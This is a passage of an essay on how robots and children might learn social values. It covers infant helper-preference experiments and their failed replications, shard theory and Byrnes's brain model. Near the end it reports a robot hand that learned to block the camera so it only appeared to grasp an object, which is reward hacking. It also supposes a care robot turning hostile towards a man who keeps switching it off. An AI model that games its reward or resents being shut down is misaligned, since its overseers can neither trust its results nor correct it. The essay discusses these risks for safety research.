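$$\lambda = (\lambda_{\text{efficiency}},\ \lambda_{\text{object distance}},\ \lambda_{\text{human distance}},\ \lambda_{\text{speed}})$$

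These numbers are the weights on the robot's objectives, so the robot still acts on a weighted sum even though the user edits a sentence. Its controller was trained with many different weightings, so the robot can change its behaviour without further training.

In one study, 24 people rated the interpretability of the rules from the better of two language models at an average of 6.35 out of 7. But they judged only text, and the robot didn't act on their preferences. In a separate test on 27 scenes, the best model's four numbers differed from hand-written targets by an average of 0.10.

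The team then ran a physical robot five times under each condition in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket. When they asked it to keep away from people, its average distance rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in the kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 in the supermarket. This is better evidence than a score on described scenes, because the researchers measured how the robot moved. But they tested only a few simple preferences, and distance is much easier to measure than harm.

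The measurements also show side effects. When the researchers asked for an efficient route in the kitchen, the average path shortened from 3.26 metres to 2.96, but the robot's average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, so the trip would have taken about 33 seconds instead of 14. Someone who read only the stored rule would not have expected the slowdown. People can read the rules to learn what the robot should be trying to do, but they still have to watch it to find out what the rules make it do.

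The system is also slow to adapt to changes. On the robot, describing a scene took an average of 9.6 seconds, and turning the rules into numbers took another 3.3. The controller keeps avoiding collisions in the meantime, but the robot travels about 3 metres at its ordinary speed before the system updates its preferences. This delay may be acceptable for keeping out of people's way, but a rule about responding to a thud would need a faster trigger. Sethuraman and colleagues add that the robot could apply the wrong preferences if a model reported a person who wasn't there or missed one who was.

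If a new preference contradicts a stored rule, the system replaces the old rule with the new one. This works well when one person changes their mind, but if the old man tells the robot to stay out of the bathroom and his daughter later tells it to go in, the robot will follow her instruction until he speaks to it again. Sethuraman and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the user about conflicting rules instead of having a model resolve them. In this flat, the robot would first have to determine which user to ask.

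## What infants show about built-in social preferences

Every robot described so far started with something people gave it, such as a list of features, a prior or a language model trained on human writing. Babies also start with something, and psychologists disagree about whether it includes a preference for those who help others. They usually test infants because infants have had little time to learn such a preference. If a baby watches a few short events and then favours a character who helped over one who got in the way, that preference is either innate or learned very early.

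If a baby reaches for a helpful puppet, that would show that the baby cares how one stranger treats another. This is more basic than the social preference that makes someone carry a neighbour's shopping, because the baby gives nothing up.

### The hill experiment

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2007. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the show the infants watched. The Climber, a red wooden circle with large plastic eyes, starts at the bottom of a hill. It moves easily up a gentle slope to a landing, then tries a steeper slope twice, falling back first from a third of the way up and then from two-thirds.

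The third attempt ends in one of two ways. In a helping event, another shape, the Helper, comes up from below and bumps the Climber twice, pushing it to the top, where it bounces up and down for several seconds. In a hindering event, a different shape comes down from above and bumps the Climber twice, and the Climber rolls end over end to the bottom. Usually, the Helper was a blue square for some babies and a yellow triangle for others.

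The babies watched the two events in alternation until they lost interest, a procedure called habituation. They were then offered both shapes. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the Helper. If babies reached at random, at least 26 of the 28 would choose the Helper in about one in 660,000 experiments.

To test whether babies just like things that push upwards, the researchers replaced the Climber with a red block that had no eyes and never moved by itself. New groups of babies reached equally often for the shape that pushed the block up and the shape that pushed it down.

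Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, quote the 2007 team's conclusion that the capacity to evaluate others in this way is "universal and unlearned". Even a perfect result at six months could not establish that it is unlearned, because a baby who is awake for ten hours a day has by then had about 1,800 hours in which to learn that helpful people are beneficial.

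### Help or a bounce

A baby's reach can have more than one explanation. Scarf and colleagues noticed that the Climber bounced only after the Helper had pushed it up. They suspected that babies like bouncing, dislike collisions, and reach for whichever shape they associate with the bounce.

They tested this on ten-month-olds by varying where the Climber bounced. When it bounced at the top, 12 of 16 babies chose the Helper. When it bounced at the bottom, after the Hinderer had pushed it down, 12 of 16 chose the Hinderer. When it bounced in both places, the babies split 8 to 8. In a separate test with no bouncing, 7 of 8 babies passed over the Helper for a neutral shape that had gone up the hill without touching the Climber. If babies cared only about helping, they should have favoured the Helper in all four tests.

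Hamlin and her co-workers replied that the babies in these tests may not have understood that the Climber was trying to reach the top. Its pupils were loose, so it often looked downhill while on the slope. It moved up and down at the same fast speed, without seeming to struggle or fall. It also kept rising between the Helper's bumps and started down before the Hinderer had touched it. A baby who didn't understand the Climber's goal would have had little except the bounce to base a choice on.

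Hamlin then showed both teams' videos to a new group of babies, aged 6 to 11 months. With her own team's videos, 20 of 24 chose the Helper. With Scarf's, only 9 of 24 did. The Climber bounced at the top in both, so a liking for bounces can't explain the difference by itself. But the two sets of videos differed in several ways at once. Also, only one version of Scarf's was available, in which the Helper was a red triangle and the Hinderer a yellow square, so a liking for yellow squares could have hidden some preference for the Helper.

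A second experiment separated the two cues. One group of babies saw a Climber that looked uphill but didn't bounce, and another saw one that bounced but didn't look steadily uphill. Hamlin reports that the babies' choices across both experiments support the social explanation.

### Replications in other laboratories

Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, cite a tally by Hamlin in which 179 of 215 infants (83%) chose the helper across the hill show and two similar shows. They tried to repeat one of the two similar shows, in which a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside. One puppet helps it lift the lid and another slams the lid shut. In the original study, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper.

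In the first attempt, 15 of 24 babies chose the helper. The researchers then asked Hamlin for advice, and a new team of experimenters followed it, including details such as playing soft music and putting animal stickers on the curtain. In the second attempt, 12 of 24 babies chose the helper, and 17 of 24 reached for the puppet on their right.

The two attempts together give 27 of 48, or 56%. A result this low would occur less than 1% of the time if the true rate were 75%, but about a third of the time if it were 60%. The attempts are therefore evidence against a strong preference in this show, but not against a weak one.

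Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill experiment in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), using animated videos from Hamlin's laboratory. They sent Hamlin recordings of their practice sessions so that she could correct their procedure before the real test. Of 32 infants, 16 chose the helper, compared with 23 of 32 who had watched the same videos in Hamlin's laboratory. The Climber stood still at the end of both events, so a bounce at the top can't explain Hamlin's result.

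A gap of seven babies between two groups of 32 would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the laboratories differed. But Schlingloff and colleagues also cite Margoni and Surian's review of 26 studies, which found an overall preference for helpful characters and larger effects in research by Hamlin and her collaborators. Her team may be better at running a delicate experiment, or something in its methods may inflate the results. Margoni and Surian warned that some failed attempts may never have been published.

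*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, ManyBabies 4, a joint project of 37 laboratories on five continents. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months on the hill show, following a plan registered in advance, and included 567 in the results. Of the infants who saw the Climber, 49.34% chose the Helper. Of those who saw an inanimate object instead, 55.85% chose the shape that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ significantly from 50% or from each other.

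If about half of the 567 infants saw the Climber, the margin of error on the first figure is about 6 percentage points. The result is therefore consistent with a slight preference for helpers, but not with a preference of 60%, let alone the 93% found in 2007. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the effect is either weaker or slower to develop than earlier studies suggested, or absent.

The original article also reported that infants who had fully habituated were more likely to choose the Helper or the upward pusher than those who hadn't (53.29% versus 49.21%). This might have meant that the others needed to watch for longer. The *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) withdrew the claim because the calculation had picked up an effect only among infants who saw the inanimate object. The main figures and the conclusions did not change.

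### Looking at helpers

Researchers can also measure how long babies look at each character. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 24 babies a puppet show over a video call. A bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit rolled it back while another ran off with it. After each rabbit had done this four times, the two appeared side by side for 30 seconds. The babies looked at the helper for an average of 10.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

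The preference was much less clear when one rabbit behaved inconsistently. In a second experiment, 48 babies saw one rabbit do the same thing five times, and another do the opposite four times and then switch. They looked at the more helpful rabbit for 12.0 seconds and at the other for 9.6, a significant difference in the analysis the researchers had planned. But on average, each baby spent only 54% of its looking time on the more helpful rabbit, not significantly more than half, and only 27 of the 48 looked longer at it. The babies also didn't look significantly longer after the rabbit switched, so they may not have noticed the change. In a third experiment, the inconsistent action came first, and the babies showed no sign of preferring the more helpful rabbit.

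If a robot used the noisy-rationality model with β = 2, four acts of help and one refusal from the neighbour would still raise the odds that she cares from even to about 37 to 1. Eleven-month-olds don't seem to keep such a running count, or if they do, their looking times don't show it.

Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested babies with far less experience, showing five-day-olds two animations side by side. In each, a ball tries to move up a slope and falls back, and a second ball then pushes it either to the top or to the bottom. Over two one-minute trials, the newborns looked at the helping animation for an average of 45.6 seconds and at the hindering one for 30.1, and 14 of 18 looked longer at helping. A repeat with another 18 newborns gave similar averages, 45.2 and 28.2 seconds, and again 14 looked longer at helping.

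In a control condition, the first ball did not move on its own and the second pushed it. Only 6 of 18 newborns looked longer at the upward push. The researchers had hoped to repeat this control too, but the first author moved to another university and lost access to newborns.

As Geraci and colleagues argue, it is hard to see how a baby could learn about helping in five days, so this is better evidence for something innate than any result at six months. It is still unclear what is innate. In the helping animation, the first ball tries to go up and finally does, while in the hindering one it tries to go up and ends at the bottom. The control makes the ball inert, which removes its attempts as well as its apparent goal, so it can't distinguish a liking for help from a liking for movement that continues in the same direction. Geraci and colleagues also leave open whether infants' earliest responses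 are moral or merely social.

### Why looking and reaching can disagree

Reaching yields one choice per baby, and that choice may be unrelated to the show if, for example, the baby habitually reaches to the right. Looking time is a graded measure, so it may detect a weaker preference in a smaller group. But it is harder to interpret, because people look at what surprises or puzzles them as well as at what they like. A baby who watches the helpful rabbit may be waiting for it to do something else.

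Looking times also differ between studies. In Hamlin's comparison of the two sets of videos, infants looked equally long at helping and hindering events. So did Schlingloff and colleagues' 15-month-olds, who looked at the final frames for 11.41 and 11.39 seconds. The newborns looked at helping at least 1.5 times as long as at hindering. The older infants saw the events one after another instead of side by side, which may explain the difference. Still, the difference makes it harder to treat the newborns' looking as an early form of the older infants' choices.

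The rabbit study (22 of 24 babies) and ManyBabies 4 (49%) differ in more than whether they measured looking or reaching. The babies in the rabbit study were also older, saw a different show, and watched it at home. The setting may matter, since Hamlin has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the laboratory but not online, according to the notes for *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, an interview. A cleaner comparison would show the same babies the same events and record both where they look and what they reach for.

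Babies might also understand helping and still reach for either character at random. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* considers whether infants take help as a sign of how two characters are related, rather than what the helper is like in general. A baby who concludes that the square is fond of the circle has learned nothing about how the square would treat anyone else, so the baby has no reason to pick it.

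### Altruism at 19 months

The study of 19-month-olds that inspired the *Overcooked* experiment found that altruism varied with family background. This is consistent with toddlers learning from the people around them, but also with an innate willingness to share, which upbringing strengthens or weakens. Families differ in many ways, perhaps including their genes, how many siblings a child has to share with and how often the child meets strangers. Comparing backgrounds can't easily separate these influences, and it doesn't reveal how many acts of sharing a child needed to see.

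*Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* links toddlers' helping to encouragement and praise from caregivers at the start of the second year, so toddlers may not learn to help mainly by watching, either. Praise works more like a reward for the right answer than a demonstration. If the old man's daughter praised her robot every time it checked on a thud, we wouldn't say it had worked out its priorities on its own.

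### What a few events could teach a baby

Even if the 2007 result had held up in every replication, it wouldn't show that babies learn values quickly. Babies could learn which shape helped by watching the events on the hill, but those events gave them no reason to like helping. That preference would have to come from before the show, either from their genes or from months of life at home. Similarly, TidyBot's language model could sort clothes correctly after a few examples because it had already learned what socks were in earlier training.

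The evidence from infants therefore doesn't prove that a robot could learn whose needs come first from a few evenings in the flat, or that social values are built in. The largest study, ManyBabies 4, found no preference for helpers, and nobody has yet reported an independent repeat of the newborn experiment with its control. But ManyBabies 4 tested only one show and one kind of response, so it could have missed an innate preference for helpers.

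## How fixed circuitry could give rise to learned social values

If babies do have an innate preference for helpers, genes must somehow produce it, and it isn't obvious how. Genes can specify that signals from the eye travel to a particular part of the brain. But when the old man's daughter notices that her father is sad, she uses concepts she learned during her life, such as who he is and what his silence at dinner means. The brain cells that store these concepts probably differ from one person to the next. An innate rule like "feel bad when someone you love is sad" would need a connection to cells whose location genes couldn't specify in advance.

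### Why genes can't point to a concept

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, turned this puzzle into an argument in 2022, starting with a similar problem in AI. Suppose engineers want a machine to value trees, so they plan to reward it according to how many trees it believes there are. The machine will form its concept of a tree while a large neural network is trained. The engineers don't know beforehand which parts of the network will represent that concept, so they can't write a program in advance to find it and count the trees.

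Turner argues that genes likewise can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear, because they shape the brain's wiring before it has learned anything. The same applies to thoughts about family or about cheating on a partner. Genes can specify circuits that respond to raw sensory signals, because the nerve cells that carry those signals are in predictable places. For example, an innate circuit could take signals from the eye, detect a cute face and trigger a reward.

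An innate circuit could connect to a person's learned concept of other people if that concept ended up in roughly the same part of everyone's brain. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place. They would then lose whatever it contributed to caring about others. He assumes that they care about others anyway, and concludes that the circuit either doesn't exist or doesn't matter much. He doesn't treat this as proof. In later notes, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 8%, then lowered it to 3%.

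The argument is a good reason to doubt that genes connect innate circuits directly to concepts, but it doesn't rule out that genes cause the brain to make the connection later, once a concept has formed.

### Rewards that shape values

Turner and Quintin Pope concluded that genes supply fairly simple reward circuits, from which people's values develop through learning. They call this shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", each of which is called a shard.

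In the summary's example, a person sees a friend smile, which activates the brain's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke, so they become more likely in similar situations. In the same way, a girl who brings her father his glasses and gets a smile might be slightly quicker to think of helping him next time. Genes don't have to specify fathers, glasses or helping, because the innate circuitry only responds to the smile. But the girl might grow up attentive to her father at home and oblivious to strangers on a bus, because the rewards strengthened thoughts she had in particular situations.

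Pope and Turner accept that the theory would fail if the brain didn't use reinforcement learning. They also assume that most of the brain's circuits start out largely random. The theory is hard to test by experiment because each person's shards should depend on their own history of rewards. It also relies heavily on the innate reward circuits, and the example of the smile doesn't explain how those circuits could respond to a friend's approval in a letter.

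### A brain that trains itself

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives a more detailed account in a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with random settings. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains logic that genes specify. That logic includes social instincts, which are innate reactions and drives that contribute to compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice.

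Byrnes estimates in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online introduction that he revised in January 2026, that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain. Early in life its output is useless and may only make the body twitch. The steering subsystem trains it by sending rewards and other signals. In Byrnes's account, people and squirrels have roughly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's steering subsystem rewards burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining status.

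The steering subsystem also has crude senses of its own. A mouse runs away when a dark patch expands overhead, because the patch may be a bird. Genes can't wire this reaction to the visual cortex, which has to learn its patterns and could store this one anywhere. But mammals also have a visual area in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, that can detect simple patterns like this without learning them. Byrnes thinks people have similar innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking.

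Small learning circuits, which Byrnes calls short-term predictors or Thought Assessors, connect the two subsystems. Each one receives signals from the learning subsystem and learns to predict one particular reaction of the steering subsystem. Suppose a spider runs across the floor and an innate detector makes the daughter jumpy. The predictor for jumpiness strengthens its connections from whatever concepts are active then, including her concept of a spider. If somebody later tells her there is a spider behind her, the predictor responds to the concept and sets off the same reaction. Genes only have to specify where the predictor's output goes, not where her brain stores the concept.

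This could go wrong if she was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared, because the predictor might link Swift with jumpiness. In the 2024 online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that the brainstem forces attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream. The predictor learns only while she is paying attention to what she sees.

### From a gosling to compassion

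Byrnes works through the simple case of goslings in another chapter, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. A gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object that it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and follows it from then on. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings have also followed boots and boxes.

On his account, the gosling's brain has a crude innate detector for anything roughly mother-like. When the detector responds, it sends a training signal to a predictor that receives input from the learned visual areas. One simple learning rule would strengthen the connection $w$ from each pattern in view by

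$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y - \hat y),$$

where $y$ is 1 when the detector responds, $\hat y$ is the predictor's current output and $\eta$ is the speed of learning. Suppose only one pattern is in view, the look of this particular goose, and its connection starts at 0. If $\eta$ is 0.5, three sightings raise the connection to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. After the sixteenth hour, $\eta$ drops to zero, so the predictor never learns to respond to anything else. The steering subsystem rewards the gosling for looking at and staying close to whatever activates the predictor.

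If the gosling sees a boot during those three hours, the same rule makes it want to follow the boot. Genes specify the detector, the timing and the reward, but the gosling's surroundings determine what it wants to follow. Byrnes finds this explanation plausible but says he hasn't read the imprinting research closely enough to know whether it is correct.

Compassion is harder to explain, because the daughter can't see her father's pain the way a gosling can see a goose. But her concept of being punched in the stomach overlaps with her concept of him being punched, so a predictor that has learned to produce a cringe for the first will produce a weaker one for the second. This gives the steering subsystem a signal about another person's feelings that an innate circuit can use.

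The circuit also has to distinguish his feelings from hers. Suppose she walks into the kitchen and finds him wincing. Byrnes proposes roughly the following sequence, which would take a fraction of a second:

1. Innate detectors respond to his face or voice and switch on a signal that she is thinking about another person. Through a predictor, a memory of him can switch it on too.
2. This signal briefly removes her attention from her own bodily feelings. Any concept of a feeling that is active now comes from her thoughts about him.
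3. A predictor trained on her own pleasure and displeasure responds to that concept. Because the signal for another person is on, the steering subsystem handles the output as his displeasure instead of hers.
4. A setting that ranges from enemy to friend determines whether his displeasure feels bad or good to her.
5. Her physiological arousal, which rises when an encounter seems important, makes the reaction stronger.

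The last three steps amount to something like

$$\text{reward} \approx a \times f \times p,$$

where $a$ is her arousal, $f$ runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and $p$ is the other person's apparent pleasure, also from −1 to +1. With invented values of $a = 0.8$, $f = 0.9$ and $p = -1$, her father's pain gives her a reward of −0.72, so she wants it to stop. If a neighbour she dislikes ($f = -0.5$) is in the same pain, she gets +0.4 and enjoys it. The circuit can therefore produce spite as well as compassion. Byrnes leaves open most of what sets $f$, but suggests that it moves towards "friend" when good things happen around someone, for instance when that person brings food to someone hungry.

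The same circuit might also make people want to be liked. Eye contact raises arousal, and people are usually thinking about whoever they make eye contact with. If the father looks at his daughter and seems pleased, he is probably pleased with her, so over time she learns to seek his approval. Byrnes thinks the desire to be liked is central to following norms. Its strength relative to compassion would depend on when the circuit usually activates. Someone who hardly reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact would grow up wanting admiration more than other people's happiness.

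### Evidence and guesswork

Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his account than the earlier ones. He considers the innate detectors, the predictors, and the two subsystems rock-solid. He feels fairly good about the role of attention and the brief simulations of other people's feelings. He calls the specific circuits, including the one for compassion, speculative and "oversimplified at best".

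Adam Marblestone, who has argued since 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, reviews the account in the magazine Asterisk. He reports that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if innate logic is concentrated there. Catherine Dulac's laboratory found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and motivate mice to seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre. These findings support the general idea that many innate signals train a learner, but none of them tests the compassion circuit.

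Byrnes cites a 2014 study by Bartal and others in which rats freed trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly towards. That would fit his circuit, but he points out that rats could behave this way without it, since they might just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. The full circuit would also predict that rats go out of their way to make rats they dislike suffer. Byrnes found no evidence of this, and wonders whether rodents have only the compassionate half of the circuit.

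Byrnes doesn't know which cells carry the signal for thinking about another person, but he guesses they are in the hypothalamus. He suggests finding the innate face detector, tracing where its output goes and studying each destination in turn. Marblestone expects that testing the theory properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

Even the idea that Byrnes considers rock-solid, that the cortex learns from scratch, has prominent opponents. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably reject it. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly explicitly accepts it.

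### The objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in 2022 that shard theory gives genes too small a role. His evidence concerns heritability, the share of variation among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 review of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. Miller cites a heritability of about 40% for political values, and other studies that found some heritability for moral and religious values.

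He adds that heritability often rises with age, and one study found that it does so for prosocial behaviour between the ages of 2 and 7. He argues that if genes set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience did the rest, genetic influence should shrink as experience accumulates. He also rejects Turner's starting point. Genes build a heart without having to locate a finished heart and work backwards from it, so he sees no reason they couldn't build complicated values in the same way.

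Pope replied with a rough guess that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Shard theory is about how they do so, and he thinks it rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution presumably never built in any mathematics. Genes might instead affect how fast a brain region learns or how its cells are first connected.

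Genes could also affect the strength of innate rewards. Suppose genes make smiles twice as rewarding to some children as to others. Identical twins who find smiles very rewarding would probably both grow up sociable, even in different homes and with different friends. Sociability would then be heritable, even though each twin learned to value their friends through experience. Byrnes uses a similar argument to explain why heritability rises with age. A child with an innate leaning towards authoritarian ideas can't adopt them before hearing of them, but by adulthood she has probably come across them and found them appealing.

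The comparison with the heart seems weaker than the evidence from twins, because a heart develops in much the same form and place in everyone, whereas a concept depends on what a person has learned. Miller also cites evidence that genetic differences affect wiring throughout the cortex. Byrnes accepts that genes determine the large-scale layout of the cortex, and compares this to an artificial neural network whose designers decide which layers connect but let training determine which patterns it recognises.

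These replies show that values can be both heritable and learned. They also mean that heritability figures can't do much to confirm shard theory, since it is compatible with nearly any figure researchers are likely to find.

### Values from a culture

Another objection is that children absorb values from their culture more than they build them up from rewards. A girl can learn that her family doesn't eat pork, and feel disgusted by the idea of eating it, without anyone rewarding or punishing her for it. On this view, evolution mainly gave people a talent for learning from a group, and the group supplies the values.

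Miller's evidence counts against part of this, because twin studies usually find that growing up in the same home has little effect on differences between people. But these studies generally compare people within one culture. If everyone in a study has learned that slavery is wrong, the study can't show where that value came from, because it can only explain differences between people.

Byrnes would also give culture a large role, but he argues that nobody comes to care about a culture's rules just by learning what they are. He points out that a reinforcement learning program whose reward is always zero will act at random forever and never start to pursue justice. On his account, a girl adopts her family's rules partly because she innately wants her family to like her.

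Songbirds offer some evidence that copying can depend on reward. As Marblestone describes in Asterisk, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times, driven by an internal reward. Dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Birdsong can't establish whether children acquire moral values in a similar way.

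### Writing drives for a machine

Byrnes expects an AI that learns like a brain to have a place in its code for a reward function, where programmers can put whatever they like. He thinks some human drives, such as curiosity early in life, are probably necessary for intelligence, but that social instincts are not. His evidence is that some high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack the usual social instincts but understand the world perfectly well. A machine could therefore become very capable without caring about anyone. To prevent this by copying human social instincts, researchers would have to work out how those instincts function and persuade developers to include them.

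Simple drives and learning have already produced many kind people, which makes the same approach attractive for robots. *Social drives 1*, a follow-up that Byrnes posted in November 2025, presents reverse-engineering human social drives as a possible source of tools for AI safety. But he doesn't want to copy all of them, and says designers might leave out status-seeking, for example. A robot's values would also depend on its experience. In shard theory, a person's values depend sensitively on past rewards, and in Byrnes's compassion circuit, experience affects whom a person treats as a friend. A care robot with such a circuit might come to treat a neighbour who keeps switching it off as an enemy, and then take satisfaction in his misfortunes.

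A designer could instead aim directly at chosen values, such as doing whatever a supervisor wants. Byrnes says that nobody knows how to implement this drive. The designer would have to connect the reward to the machine's own concept of what the supervisor wants, which is the same problem as finding its concept of a tree. Engineers, unlike genes, can examine the network after training, but Byrnes doubts that this is enough. There could be millions of concepts, some may be too hard to interpret, and they would keep changing as the machine learned. A company that paused its machine to check them might also lose to a less careful competitor.

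Designers could avoid the search by rewarding visible results, but the machine might then find a way to get the reward without doing what they meant. In one case, people trained a simulated robot hand by approving its behaviour, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Byrnes argues that there is no principled difference between a clever solution the designer hadn't thought of and a loophole in their instructions, so a method that finds clever solutions will also find loopholes.

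How much of this applies to household robots depends on how engineers build them. Marblestone notes that if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Several of the robots that learned preferences quickly, such as TidyBot, already rely on language models. Byrnes says these models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, which works very differently in them than in people.

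A robot trained by behavioural cloning can copy people without a motive, but a child who sees her mother go to the bathroom after a thud has to pay attention to her mother and want to do the same. Evidence from newborns suggests that the brainstem directs attention to faces and speech. Byrnes suspects that a machine with curiosity but no such guidance might spend its time finding patterns in clouds. The desire to be liked could give the child a motive to copy, and would make her more likely to copy people whose approval matters to her.

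An IRL robot also lacks this motive. Like a sociopath, it can still work out what other people want. It can infer that the daughter puts falls before tablets, but it acts on that ranking only because engineers programmed it to maximise the inferred reward. If Byrnes is right, innate drives that such a robot lacks are part of why a child can pick up a value from only a few events at home. Engineers can partly compensate by giving the robot far more recordings than a child would need, but they then have to choose whom it should copy.
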